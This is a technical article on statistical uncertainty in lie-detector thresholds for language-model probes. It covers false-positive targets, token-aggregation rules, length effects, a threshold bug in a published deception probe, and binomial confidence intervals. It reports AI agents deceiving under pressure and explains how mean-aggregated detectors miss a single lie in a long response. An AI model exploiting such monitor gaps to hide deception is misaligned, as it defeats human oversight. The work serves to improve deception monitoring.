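# Statistical uncertainty in lie-detector thresholds at very low false-positive rates

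## What a lie-detector threshold is and why it is set at 1% or 0.1%

A lie detector for a language model scores each of the model's responses, giving higher scores to responses that are more likely to be lies. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and the detector flags every response that scores above it for review by a person or a second model. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags only a small share of honest responses, most often 1%. Few honest responses score that high, so a handful of extreme scores determines the threshold, which in turn affects the share of lies the detector catches.

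*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as an assertion the model believes to be false, and takes the model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. A model that gives a wrong date because it never learned the right one is mistaken, not lying, so a lie detector should not flag the answer.

### From activations to a flag

The kind of detector that needs the least computation is an activation probe. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes one layer's activations as input. It's usually linear, which means it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products. If *h* is the list of activations at a token and *w* is the list of weights, the token score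 is the dot product *w · h*, which measures how far the activations point in the direction *w*.

The weights *w* come from examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, give a model the start of a true sentence, such as one about the reclassification of Pluto, and stop before the fact is complete. They do this once with an instruction describing the assistant as honest and once with an instruction describing it as deceptive. The answer's words are the same in both versions, so any difference in their activations must come from the instruction. The weights can be calculated by subtracting the average "honest" activations from the average "deceptive" ones, or by logistic regression, which finds the boundary that best separates the two groups.

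A further rule combines the token scores into one score for the whole response. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) takes the mean over the tokens of the answer. Other rules exist, and the choice affects the threshold.

The response score has no natural units, so a score of 1.7 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses. Bajwa and Poesio point out that logistic-regression scores centre on zero, unlike difference-of-means scores, and that no single threshold carries over from one kind of probe to the other, or from the training data to new data. Someone therefore has to score responses of a known kind and choose the threshold from those scores. Detectors that use no activations need a threshold too. Cooney and colleagues also had a separate language model grade its confidence, from 0 to 10, that a response was a lie. They counted responses graded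 8 or above as lies, a cutoff they chose by rule of thumb.

### Two rates and the usual procedure

Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that score above the threshold. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of lies that score above it. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but cannot increase it. A threshold together with its false-positive rate and recall is called an operating point, and every detector has a range of them.

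Recall can rise steeply with the false-positive rate in this range. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put AI agents under pressure while they ran errands in simulated everyday apps, then compared what the agents reported with what they had done. A probe for false claims caught 7 of the 37 offending runs (18.9%) at a false-positive rate of 1%, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. These operating points are slightly irregular because the false-positive rate counts single turns and the recall counts whole runs. Someone who aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% but got 2% would have reported three times the recall.

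Most researchers fix the false-positive rate and accept whatever recall comes with it. One reason is that the false-positive rate depends only on honest responses, which are easy to collect. Lies are harder to collect. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks examples of deception that anyone can label with confidence.

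A threshold can instead be set to reach a fixed recall, but the false-positive rate then varies with the data. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, held recall at 90%. A probe trained on the same dataset it was tested on flagged 0.3% of honest responses from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Probes trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest responses for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen.

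The usual procedure starts from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions released in 2023. The model answers the instructions, the detector scores the answers, and the researcher sets the threshold so that 1% of the scores are above it. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds for three of their four detectors this way. Al Zami and colleagues describe the same procedure for Liars' Bench, a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four openly available models. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses Alpaca differently, subtracting the median Alpaca score from each probe's scores.

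For a target false-positive rate α, the threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the honest scores. If the target is 1%, the threshold is the 0.99 quantile, or 99th percentile, which is the value with 99% of the honest scores at or below it. With 1,000 Alpaca answers, ten score above this threshold.

All this assumes that the Alpaca answers are honest and that they resemble the responses the detector will be used on, and either assumption can be wrong.

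### Why the rate has to be low

In the scheme that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, a lie detector screens responses during training. Flagged responses go to expensive, trusted reviewers, and a cheap labeller handles the rest. If the detector flags a large share of the honest responses, the savings disappear. In a cheaper variant, flagged responses get a negative reward without review, so each false alarm trains the model away from an honest answer.

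The bigger problem is that lies may be rare. Suppose a model writes 1,000,000 responses, 100 of which are lies, and a detector with 90% recall catches 90 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 honest responses. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that are lies, is then 90 out of roughly 10,090, or 0.9%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there are about 1,000 false alarms and precision rises to 8.3%. Even at 0.01%, with about 100 false alarms, slightly more than half of the flags are wrong.

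The general formula, with π for the share of responses that are lies, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, is

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

When π is tiny, precision is roughly π*r*/*f*, as long as the result is small. Lowering the false-positive rate *f* from 1% to 0.1% therefore multiplies precision by nearly ten, which is the reason for choosing the lower rate. Published work on lie detectors mostly stops at 1%, so the 0.1% figure is based more on this arithmetic than on established practice.

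The calculation assumes that recall stays at 90% as the threshold rises, which is generous because real detectors lose recall. If recall fell to 20% at a 0.1% false-positive rate, precision would be about 2%, and the detector would miss 80 of the 100 lies. The figure of 100 lies in a million is only illustrative, since nobody has a good estimate for ordinary use. The share can be much higher in tests designed to provoke deception. Across nine models, Zhang and colleagues report judged deception rates from zero (Claude Opus 5) to 24.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). If a quarter of all responses were lies, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 97%, leaving little reason to require a 0.1% rate. The low rates matter when the monitored model nearly always tells the truth.

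### Target, observed and true rates

"A false-positive rate of 1%" can mean any of three numbers. The target rate is the one the researcher aims for. The observed rate is the share of honest responses above the threshold in a particular sample. The true rate is the share the detector would flag among all honest responses of the kind it will be used on. The true rate determines how many false alarms to expect in use, but nobody can observe it directly.

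The researcher chooses the threshold so that the false-positive rate in a calibration sample of honest responses matches the target, so that match is not evidence about the true rate. A separate test sample of honest responses does provide evidence, but chance affects its false-positive count too, so a careful report includes a confidence interval.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a case in which the target false-positive rate, the rate in the calibration sample and the rate in the test sample all differed. The monitors predict whether an AI agent will obey an instruction that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. They aren't lie detectors, but the threshold works the same way. Gao aimed for a rate of 10%. To leave room for error, the rule set the threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, so only 4% lay above it. On test cases, the monitor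 raised a false alarm in 14 of 75 (18.7%), and a version that also used the visible text did so in 15 (20.0%). The true rate for the test cases is unknown, though 10% looks too low. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same population, chance would produce 14 or more false alarms less than 0.2% of the time, so the two sets probably differed.

### What AUROC leaves out

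Many papers summarise a detector with a different number, the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sweep the threshold from the highest score to the lowest, plot recall against the false-positive rate, and measure the area under the resulting curve. The same number is the probability that a randomly chosen lie outscores a randomly chosen honest response, with ties counting half:

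AUROC = P(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ P(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻),

where *S*⁺ is the score of a lie and *S*⁻ that of an honest response. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

The ROC curve covers every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, so rates up to 1% can add at most 0.01 to the area under it, the AUROC. Suppose a detector scores 2% of honest responses above every lie and the other 98% below every lie. Its AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags only 1% of honest responses is higher than the score of every lie, so it catches none of them. Suppose a second detector scores half of the lies above every honest response, and the other half have the same distribution of scores as honest responses. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it can catch half of the lies with no false positives. The second detector is much better for monitoring a million mostly honest responses.

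A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most or all lies at a strict threshold. Al Zami and colleagues tested a probe on responses in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it had been shown to know it. The AUROC was 0.936, but at the threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca answers, the probe caught none of the 139 lies. The different comparison groups may partly explain this gap, since the AUROC compares the lies with honest answers from the same dataset, while the threshold comes from Alpaca. But even when the threshold is set to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, a higher AUROC can go with fewer lies caught. The same probe had an average AUROC of 0.778 over five datasets and caught 32% of lies, while a detector built to track what the model knows had a higher average AUROC, 0.825, and caught 21%.

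AUROC and recall at a low false-positive rate can also move in opposite directions for the same monitor. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts refusals to focus on false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% target rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at 5% got worse, and Gao had already seen the test results, so this example shows little more than that the two measures can diverge.

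There are still decent reasons to report AUROC. It lets researchers compare detectors whose scores have different scales, and it helps them assess whether a model's activations contain any usable signal. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it for these reasons, but acknowledges that detectors in real use need strict limits on false positives because over-flagging penalises honest behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio adopt the argument that ranking is what matters in monitoring. That argument seems right but incomplete, because a reviewer with limited time reads only the top of the ranking, and AUROC gives the top very little weight.

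### One score in a hundred

AUROC is also easier to estimate, because it uses every honest score, while a 1% threshold depends only on the most extreme ones. In a calibration sample of 100 honest responses, for example, exactly one may score above the threshold, so the threshold must fall between the highest and second-highest scores. If the top three scores are 3.4, 2.1 and 2.0, any threshold from 2.1 up to just under 3.4 flags 1% of the sample, and whether the detector catches a lie that scores 2.8 depends on which threshold the researcher's software returns. If an ordinary response replaced the top-scoring one, the threshold would have to fall between 2.0 and 2.1, and the detector would certainly catch that lie.

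A 0.1% threshold has the same problem with 1,000 honest responses. With only 100, no threshold can give an observed rate of 0.1%, because the lowest possible rate above zero is 1%. Some test sets are too small for even a 1% rate. One that Bajwa and Poesio use has 27 honest examples, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 3.7%.

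## Turning token scores into one score for each response

An activation probe scores every token, but a reviewer receives whole responses, so an aggregation rule has to turn each response's token scores into one number. The rule affects which honest responses end up in the top 1%, and therefore where the threshold falls. Taking the mean tends to put too many short responses in the top 1%, and taking the maximum too many long ones.

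### Seven aggregation rules

Let *z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₙ be the token scores of a response with *n* tokens, where *z*ⱼ = *w · h*ⱼ. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six rules for combining token scores, using probes that detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested several rules on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, including a seventh that uses a moving average. Neither paper was about detecting lies, but the rules work the same way on a lie detector's token scores.

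| Rule | Response score | Effect on the highest honest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (*z*₁ + … + *z*ₙ)/*n* | Lone high tokens average out; short responses vary most and supply most of the extremes |
| Maximum | max *z*ⱼ | One high token is enough; scores rise with length |
| Last token | *z*ₙ | No averaging, so one odd final token can cause a flag; length has no direct effect |
| Rolling-mean maximum | highest value of (*z*ᵢ + *z*ᵢ₊₁ + …)/*T*, over all runs of *T* consecutive tokens | Lone high tokens shrink by a factor of *T*; scores still rise with length |
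| Moving-average maximum | max *e*ⱼ, where *e*₀ = 0 and *e*ⱼ = α*z*ⱼ + (1 − α)*e*ⱼ₋₁ | Lone high tokens shrink by a factor of 1/α; scores still rise with length |
| Softmax | Σ *p*ⱼ*z*ⱼ, where *p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ/φ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ/φ) | Between the mean and the maximum, depending on φ |
| Attention | Σ *a*ⱼ(*v · h*ⱼ), where *a*ⱼ = exp(*q · h*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*q · h*ₖ) | Like the mean if the weights *a*ⱼ are even, like a single token if one weight dominates |

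A single token that scores 10 above the others raises the mean of a 100-token response by only 0.1, but it raises the maximum by 10. The rolling mean falls between the two. McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens, so the same token would raise the response score by at most 0.25. A response with fewer than 40 tokens contains no full window, so it needs a different rule from longer responses, such as taking the plain mean.

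The moving average smooths much less. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the newest token half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The result varies about as much as a plain mean of three independent token scores.

In the softmax rule, each token's weight depends on its own score. A very high φ gives the mean and a very low φ gives the maximum. If the token scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the softmax score levels off at about σ²/φ above the mean as responses get longer, while the maximum keeps rising.

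In training, the attention rule learns a direction *q*, which determines how much weight each token gets, and a direction *v*, which determines each token's score. Sometimes most of the weight goes to a few tokens. In an example from Bajwa and Poesio, a reply agrees with a user's false claim, and their attention probe puts 0.38 of the weight on the word that repeats the claim. However long such a reply is, its score varies at least as much as an average of about seven independent tokens (1/0.38² ≈ 6.9).

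All of these rules require first choosing which tokens to include. Cooney and colleagues, for example, leave out the model's reasoning. When training probes for high-stakes situations, Bajwa and Poesio remove the formatting markers that separate chat turns. Those markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both classes, so they diluted the average.

No single rule for combining token scores works best on every task, because the evidence may be spread across a whole response or confined to one word. In detecting high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues got their best results with attention, softmax and the mean, and consistently poor results with the last token. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. Even their best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. For sycophancy,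 where the model agrees with a user's false belief, Bajwa and Poesio got their best results with the last token (an AUROC of 0.879 on arithmetic questions) and their worst with the mean, because their replies followed a template and differed mostly in the last word. For deception, their logistic-regression probe did better with the mean than with the last token, with AUROCs of 0.722 and 0.571 on new kinds of data.

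Some evidence suggests that the aggregation rule matters less than other choices. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* analysed 2,000 deception probes and found that the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the aggregation rule did. But the paper reports its gains as areas under a curve, which depend very little on the top 1% of honest scores.

### Long responses, short responses and the same threshold

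Suppose each token of an honest response exceeds the threshold with probability *p*, independently of the others. The maximum stays below the threshold only if every token does, so the chance of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a probability *p* of 0.0001 of scoring above the threshold, the maximum exceeds the threshold in 1% of 100-token responses, 9.5% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token responses. Reducing the rate to 1% for 10,000-token responses requires a *p* of about one in a million. If token scores are normally distributed, the threshold must rise from 3.7 to 4.75 standard deviations above the average. The detector then misses any short lie whose highest token score is 4 standard deviations above the average.

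A calibration sample with the right mix of lengths gives the right overall false-positive rate, but the rate still differs between short and long responses. Suppose 90% of honest responses have 100 tokens and 10% have 1,000. A threshold that flags 1% of the whole sample flags about 0.5% of the short responses and 5.2% of the long ones. The long responses therefore produce just over half the false alarms. If users later start asking for longer answers, the overall false-positive rate rises even though the detector and threshold haven't changed.

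The mean has the opposite problem, because short responses exceed the threshold by chance more often than long ones. If token scores are independent with standard deviation σ, the mean of *n* of them has standard deviation σ/√*n*, which is 0.1σ for a 100-token response and 0.71σ for a two-token one. A threshold that 1% of 100-token responses exceed is only 0.23σ above the average, so 37% of two-token responses exceed it by chance, while almost no 1,000-token responses do.

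Real token scores aren't independent. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and a whole response may score high because of its topic or tone. If every pair of tokens in a response has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is

(σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which approaches ρσ² as the response gets longer, instead of approaching zero. With ρ = 0.1, a 100-token response carries about as much information as nine independent tokens. Long responses are then noisier than under independence, and the gap between long and short ones narrows. The next table gives the false-positive rate at each length when the threshold suits 100-token responses, assuming normal token scores with the same average at every length.

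| Tokens in the response | Maximum, independent tokens | Mean, independent tokens | Mean, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 37% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | about 0% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 63% | about 0% | 0.8% |

For the maximum, the kind of correlation matters. Short runs of high-scoring tokens don't reduce the false-alarm rate for long responses once the threshold accounts for them. Suppose runs average five tokens and *p* = 0.0001. A 10,000-token response then contains 0.2 runs on average, so its chance of a false alarm drops from 63% to about 18%. The rate for 100-token responses also drops, from 1% to 0.2%. If a researcher lowers the threshold to bring the 100-token rate back to 1%, the 10,000-token rate returns to 63%.

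Correlation across the whole response does help. In the extreme case where all of a response's tokens have the same score, the maximum equals the mean and length has no effect. Actual responses probably have both kinds of correlation, so only measurement can tell how fast the false-positive rate grows. (Whole responses can also be correlated with one another, which is a separate problem.)

### What happened to Gemini's probes on long prompts

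Kramár and colleagues measured the effect of length on a very large scale. Their probes are meant to detect cyber misuse in users' prompts, not lies in a model's responses. For each probe, they chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on a validation set of short prompts, rather than aiming for a fixed false-positive rate. The weighted error counted a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much as a percentage point of missed attacks.

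They then tested the probes on short prompts and on 812 benign long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories before or after coding requests from the short test set. Both sets therefore contain the same kind of request, but the long prompts also contain far more code.

| Rule | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
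|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Moving-average maximum | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Multi-head maximum (20 heads) | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-mean maximum with attention weights | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

On short benign prompts, the mean, the moving-average maximum and the 20-head maximum all had false-positive rates close to 1%. On long benign prompts, the rates were 0.5% for the mean, 13.55% for the moving-average maximum and 82.14% for the 20-head maximum. The short-prompt results gave no reason to expect these differences.

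The multi-head maximum did worst because it adds up 20 maxima, each of which can rise as the prompt gets longer. Each of its 20 heads picks the highest-scoring token in its own learned direction, and the probe sums the results. A version with fewer heads flagged 7.76% of the long benign prompts.

The false-positive rate for the moving-average maximum rose much less than it would have if token scores were independent. Even if the short prompts had averaged 10,000 tokens, the long ones would be 90 times as long, and independence would raise a 1% rate to about 60%. The observed rate of 13.55% suggests that token scores within a prompt are strongly correlated, or that repository code seldom scores high on this probe.

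The mean probe missed 99% of long attacks. Its 0.5% looks like the best result in the table because almost nothing, benign or malicious, exceeded the threshold. A 100-token attack makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so even if each of its tokens scored 50 above the rest, the mean would rise by less than 0.006. (The paper gives two counts of long attacks, 1,718 and, after removing overlap with the training data, 436, but a 99% miss rate is disastrous with either.) A lie detector that averages over a response has the same weakness if the model tells one lie in a long and otherwise honest report.

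The rolling-mean maximum with attention weights used ten-token windows and kept both error rates low on long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. An attention probe also trained on long prompts did about as well, flagging 1.17% of benign prompts and missing 1.34% of attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much. Neither result guarantees the false-positive rate at other lengths. Researchers can check this by reporting the rate separately for short, medium and long honest responses. They can also set a separate threshold for each group, but each threshold then depends on fewer responses.

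### A threshold computed from tokens and applied to responses

Confusing tokens with responses can change a detector's reported performance. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published a deception probe that many later researchers have built on. Cooney and colleagues give its reported recall as at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. They couldn't reproduce that performance when they rebuilt the probe from its description, and succeeded only by copying a step in the released code that didn't match the description.

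The method as described sets the threshold in the usual way, at the 99th percentile of the Alpaca answers' mean scores. The released code instead pooled the token scores from all the answers and took the 99th percentile of the pool. Both versions flag a response when its mean score exceeds the threshold, so the code compared response means with a threshold that 1% of individual tokens exceed.

After Cooney and colleagues corrected this step, recall on a dataset called Roleplaying fell from 96% to 73.2%. Bajwa and Poesio describe the dataset as 371 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive answer, in which the model plays a character with an incentive to lie. Correcting the threshold doesn't change any response's score, so about 23% of the lies must have scored between the two thresholds. The pooled threshold was the lower one and probably flagged more than 1% of the Alpaca answers, though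 the replication doesn't report how many.

The pooled threshold was too low, which is odd because averaging should have made it too high. Suppose every answer has 100 tokens with independent, normally distributed scores. The 99th percentile of the token scores is 2.33 standard deviations above the average, while the 99th percentile of the response means is 0.23 of those standard deviations above it. A detector that compared response means with the token threshold would flag almost no honest answers and miss many lies. Correcting the mistake would raise recall, but in the replication recall fell by 23 points.

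Differences in reply length can change whether the share of tokens above a threshold is larger or smaller than the share of responses above it. The token share is the number of high tokens divided by the number of all tokens, so a 100-token reply counts fifty times as much as a two-token reply. The response share counts each reply once. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 honest replies have 100 tokens each and the other 20 have two. The short replies are 2% of the responses but only 40 of the 98,040 tokens, or 0.04%.

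Now suppose the tokens in the long replies average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the tokens in the short replies all score around 2. The short replies hardly affect the pool, and its 99th percentile is about 1.17. The means of the long replies are all far below that, but all 20 short replies exceed it, so the detector flags 2% of honest responses instead of 1%. A threshold computed from the response means would be about 2, because only ten of the 20 short replies could exceed it. A lie with a mean of 1.6 exceeds the pooled threshold but not the correct one, so correcting the error lowers recall, as it did in the replication.

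This is only a possible explanation. Cooney and colleagues give no cause for the direction of the error. They say one might not have expected the discrepancy to matter much, and point out that the original authors had found the choice of threshold unstable. Recall changed a lot after small changes, such as using a different layer.

A few very large token scores could have the same effect even if all the replies were equally long. If 2% of 100-token replies each contained one token that scored 200, that token alone would raise their means to about 2. Such tokens would be only 0.02% of the pool, so the pooled threshold would again be about 1.17 and the detector would flag 2% of the replies. Someone could tell the two explanations apart by checking the lengths and highest token scores of the Alpaca answers whose means exceed the pooled threshold.

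### Counting the unit that gets flagged

If a detector flags whole responses, its false-positive rate has to be a share of responses. The calibration code should score each honest response exactly as the detector will in use, with the same aggregation rule and choice of tokens, and then set the threshold at a percentile of those scores. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which studies how confident models are when they state falsehoods, similarly averages token probabilities within each response before averaging over responses, so a long response counts no more than a short one.

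Another way to avoid the confusion is to use a detector that reads one token per response. Cooney and colleagues ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and apply a probe to the token where it answers yes or no. They ask the same question after each Alpaca answer when they set the threshold, so every response contributes one score whatever its length. On prompted lies, this detector had a median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest responses it leaves unflagged) of 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the probe that averages over the answer. The two probes were also trained on different data, so aggregation may explain little of the gap.

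The unit can also be larger than a response, such as an agent's whole run. *AgentDecept* measures false positives per turn and recall per run. Its combined detector for false claims, concealment and evasion caught 35.9% of offending runs at a false-positive rate of 2% per turn. If one flagged turn is enough to send a run to a reviewer, the false-positive rate per honest run is higher. With 20 turns and independent false alarms, it would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Turns within a run are probably correlated, which would lower the rate, but finding the actual figure requires counting how many honest runs are flagged.

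Counting tokens also makes a sample look larger than it is. A reviewer sees replies, and only ten of the 1,000 replies in the example lie above the correct threshold. The same replies contain 98,040 tokens in total, and about 980 of those tokens lie above the pooled threshold, which can seem like plenty of data for estimating a 1% tail.

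## What a count of false alarms says about the true false-positive rate

Suppose a researcher has already fixed the threshold and runs the detector on 1,000 new honest responses. The detector flags ten of them, so the observed false-positive rate is 1%. The true rate could easily be 0.6% or 1.6%, because another 1,000 responses would probably have given a different count. Ten false alarms give only a rough estimate of the true rate, because the estimate's precision depends mostly on the number of false alarms.

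This calculation works only if the threshold came from other data. A threshold picked from these same 1,000 responses would flag ten of them by design, and its error needs a different calculation.

### The binomial model

Let *f* be the true false-positive rate and *n* the number of honest responses (not tokens). If the detector flags each response with probability *f*, independently of the others, the number of false alarms *X* has a binomial distribution:

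P(*X* = *x*) = C(*n*, *x*) *f*ˣ(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ˣ,

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* responses out of *n*. With a true rate of 1% and 100 responses, there are no false alarms 36.6% of the time, one 37.0% of the time, two 18.5% of the time and three or more 7.9% of the time. Three researchers could test the same detector at the same threshold and report rates of 0%, 1% and 2%.

Each response adds 1 to the count with probability *f* and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of *f*(1 − *f*). Variances of independent quantities add up, so the count has variance *nf*(1 − *f*). Dividing the count by *n* gives the observed rate, and the standard error of that rate is

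√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*).

Simić (2020) proves in *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* that, for any classifier that scores its inputs, the share of held-out negatives above a given score equals the true false-positive rate on average and has variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of negatives. For a true rate of 1%, the standard error is 1 percentage point with 100 honest responses and 0.31 points with 1,000.

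The important quantity is usually the standard error as a fraction of the rate itself. When *f* is small, that fraction is roughly 1/√(*nf*), where *nf* is the expected number of false alarms. With ten expected false alarms, the standard error is about 32% of the rate, whether they come from 1,000 honest responses at 1% or 10,000 at 0.1%. Honest responses that the detector does not flag add almost nothing to the relative precision.

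Simić also gives a bound on the gap between the true and observed false-positive rates that holds for every threshold at once, whatever the true rate is. With 1,000 responses and 95% confidence, the two rates differ by at most 4.3 percentage points. That margin may be good enough for a rate near 50%, but it is too wide to distinguish a detector that flags 1% of honest responses from one that flags 5%.

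### Three confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range for the true rate, calculated from the count. If many researchers each drew a fresh sample and calculated an interval by the same method, the share of intervals that contained the true rate would be the method's coverage. Statisticians disagree about whether a 95% method should have coverage of at least 95% or about 95%. In either case, the 95% describes the method and doesn't mean that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate.

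The textbook method is the Wald interval. It takes the observed rate *f̂* = *x*/*n* and adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard errors:

*f̂* ± 1.96 √(*f̂*(1 − *f̂*)/*n*).

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It contains every rate *f* that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of *f̂*. Solving for *f* gives

(*x* + 1.92)/(*n* + 3.84) ± (1.96√*n*/(*n* + 3.84)) √(*f̂*(1 − *f̂*) + 0.96/*n*).

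The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the true false-positive rate at which the observed number of false alarms or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which that number or more would occur 2.5% of the time. The limits have no simple formula for most counts, but any statistics package will calculate them.

| False alarms | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
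|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 of 100 | −0.95% to 2.95% | 0.18% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 1 of 1,000 | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

One false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true false-positive rate above 5%. One in 1,000 is compatible with a rate above 0.5%, more than five times the 0.1% that a researcher would report. With ten in 1,000, the highest compatible rate is still nearly four times the lowest.

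### Why the Wald interval fails near zero

The negative limits in the table are harmless, since anyone can replace them with zero. The upper limits are a more serious problem because they can be too low. The Wald interval uses a standard error calculated from the observed count, so a sample that happens to contain few false alarms gives both a low estimate and a short interval around it. With no false alarms, the interval has zero width. In the example with a true rate of 1% and 100 responses, that happens 36.6% of the time, and the "95%" interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

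A larger sample fixes this more slowly than one might expect. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives the coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. It recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials and drops again to 85.2% at 954.

The first drop in coverage occurs between 591 and 592 trials. With exactly one event, the upper Wald limit is about 2.96/*n*, which is just above the true rate of 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592. About 15% of samples have exactly one event, so coverage falls by about 15 percentage points. At 592 trials, the interval lies entirely below the true rate in about 20% of samples and entirely above it in less than 1%, so nearly all the errors make the detector look better than it is.

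By the same arithmetic, the drop comes at 296 honest responses for a true rate of 1% and at nearly 3,000 for 0.1%. Both are ordinary sizes for a test sample.

Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected count is at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues show that neither rule is safe, because in large samples the interval's coverage can still drop to 87.0% with an expected count of 5 or more and to 90.5% with 10 or more. The corresponding minimums for the Wilson interval are 93.6% and 93.8%. Applying either rule also requires knowing the true rate, which is what the interval is meant to estimate.

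### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

The Clopper-Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage, whatever the true rate. It usually has more, because counts are whole numbers and the tail probabilities seldom equal exactly 2.5%. With a true rate of 1% and 100 responses, the interval contains the true rate when there are three or fewer false alarms, which happens 98.2% of the time. The Wilson interval contains it when there are two or fewer, which happens 92.1% of the time.

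Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend methods whose coverage is close to 95% on average over all possible true rates. For 40 trials or fewer, they favour the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval. For larger samples, they suggest the simpler Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two events and two non-events to the data and then applies the Wald formula. The simplicity isn't worth it at very low rates, where the interval can include impossible negative values. For one false alarm in 100, it runs from −0.3% to 6.1%.

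Several statisticians objected in the discussion printed with the paper. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta disputed the premise that too much coverage is as bad as too little, and asked how much wider the guarantee makes the intervals. They compared the recommended intervals with two less conservative exact methods, whose coverage also never drops below 95%. With 25 trials, both exact intervals were shorter on average than the Wilson interval when the true rate was below 10%.

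Brown and colleagues replied that the exact intervals could be 8% to 10% longer elsewhere in the range, which they didn't consider negligible. They also argued that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a strict guarantee calculated from one is less valuable than it sounds. This argument is fair for lie detectors, because the responses labeled honest are seldom fully independent and some may be mislabeled.

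For very low false-positive rates, though, the dispute matters less, because the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson upper limits in the table are almost identical, and the upper limit is the one that matters to someone worried about false alarms. The two methods differ at the lower end, where the Wilson interval sometimes starts too high. In large samples, its coverage falls to 83.8% in the worst case, when the expected number of false alarms is about 0.18, as with 176 responses and a true rate of 0.1%. Even one false alarm then puts the whole interval above the true rate. This error overstates the false-positive rate, which is safer than understating it.

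Clopper-Pearson therefore seems the better default. Its upper limit is almost no looser than Wilson's, and its guarantee applies to each limit separately. The Wilson interval has no such guarantee, because its errors at the two ends partly cancel and only the total error rate is close to 5%.

### No false alarms at all

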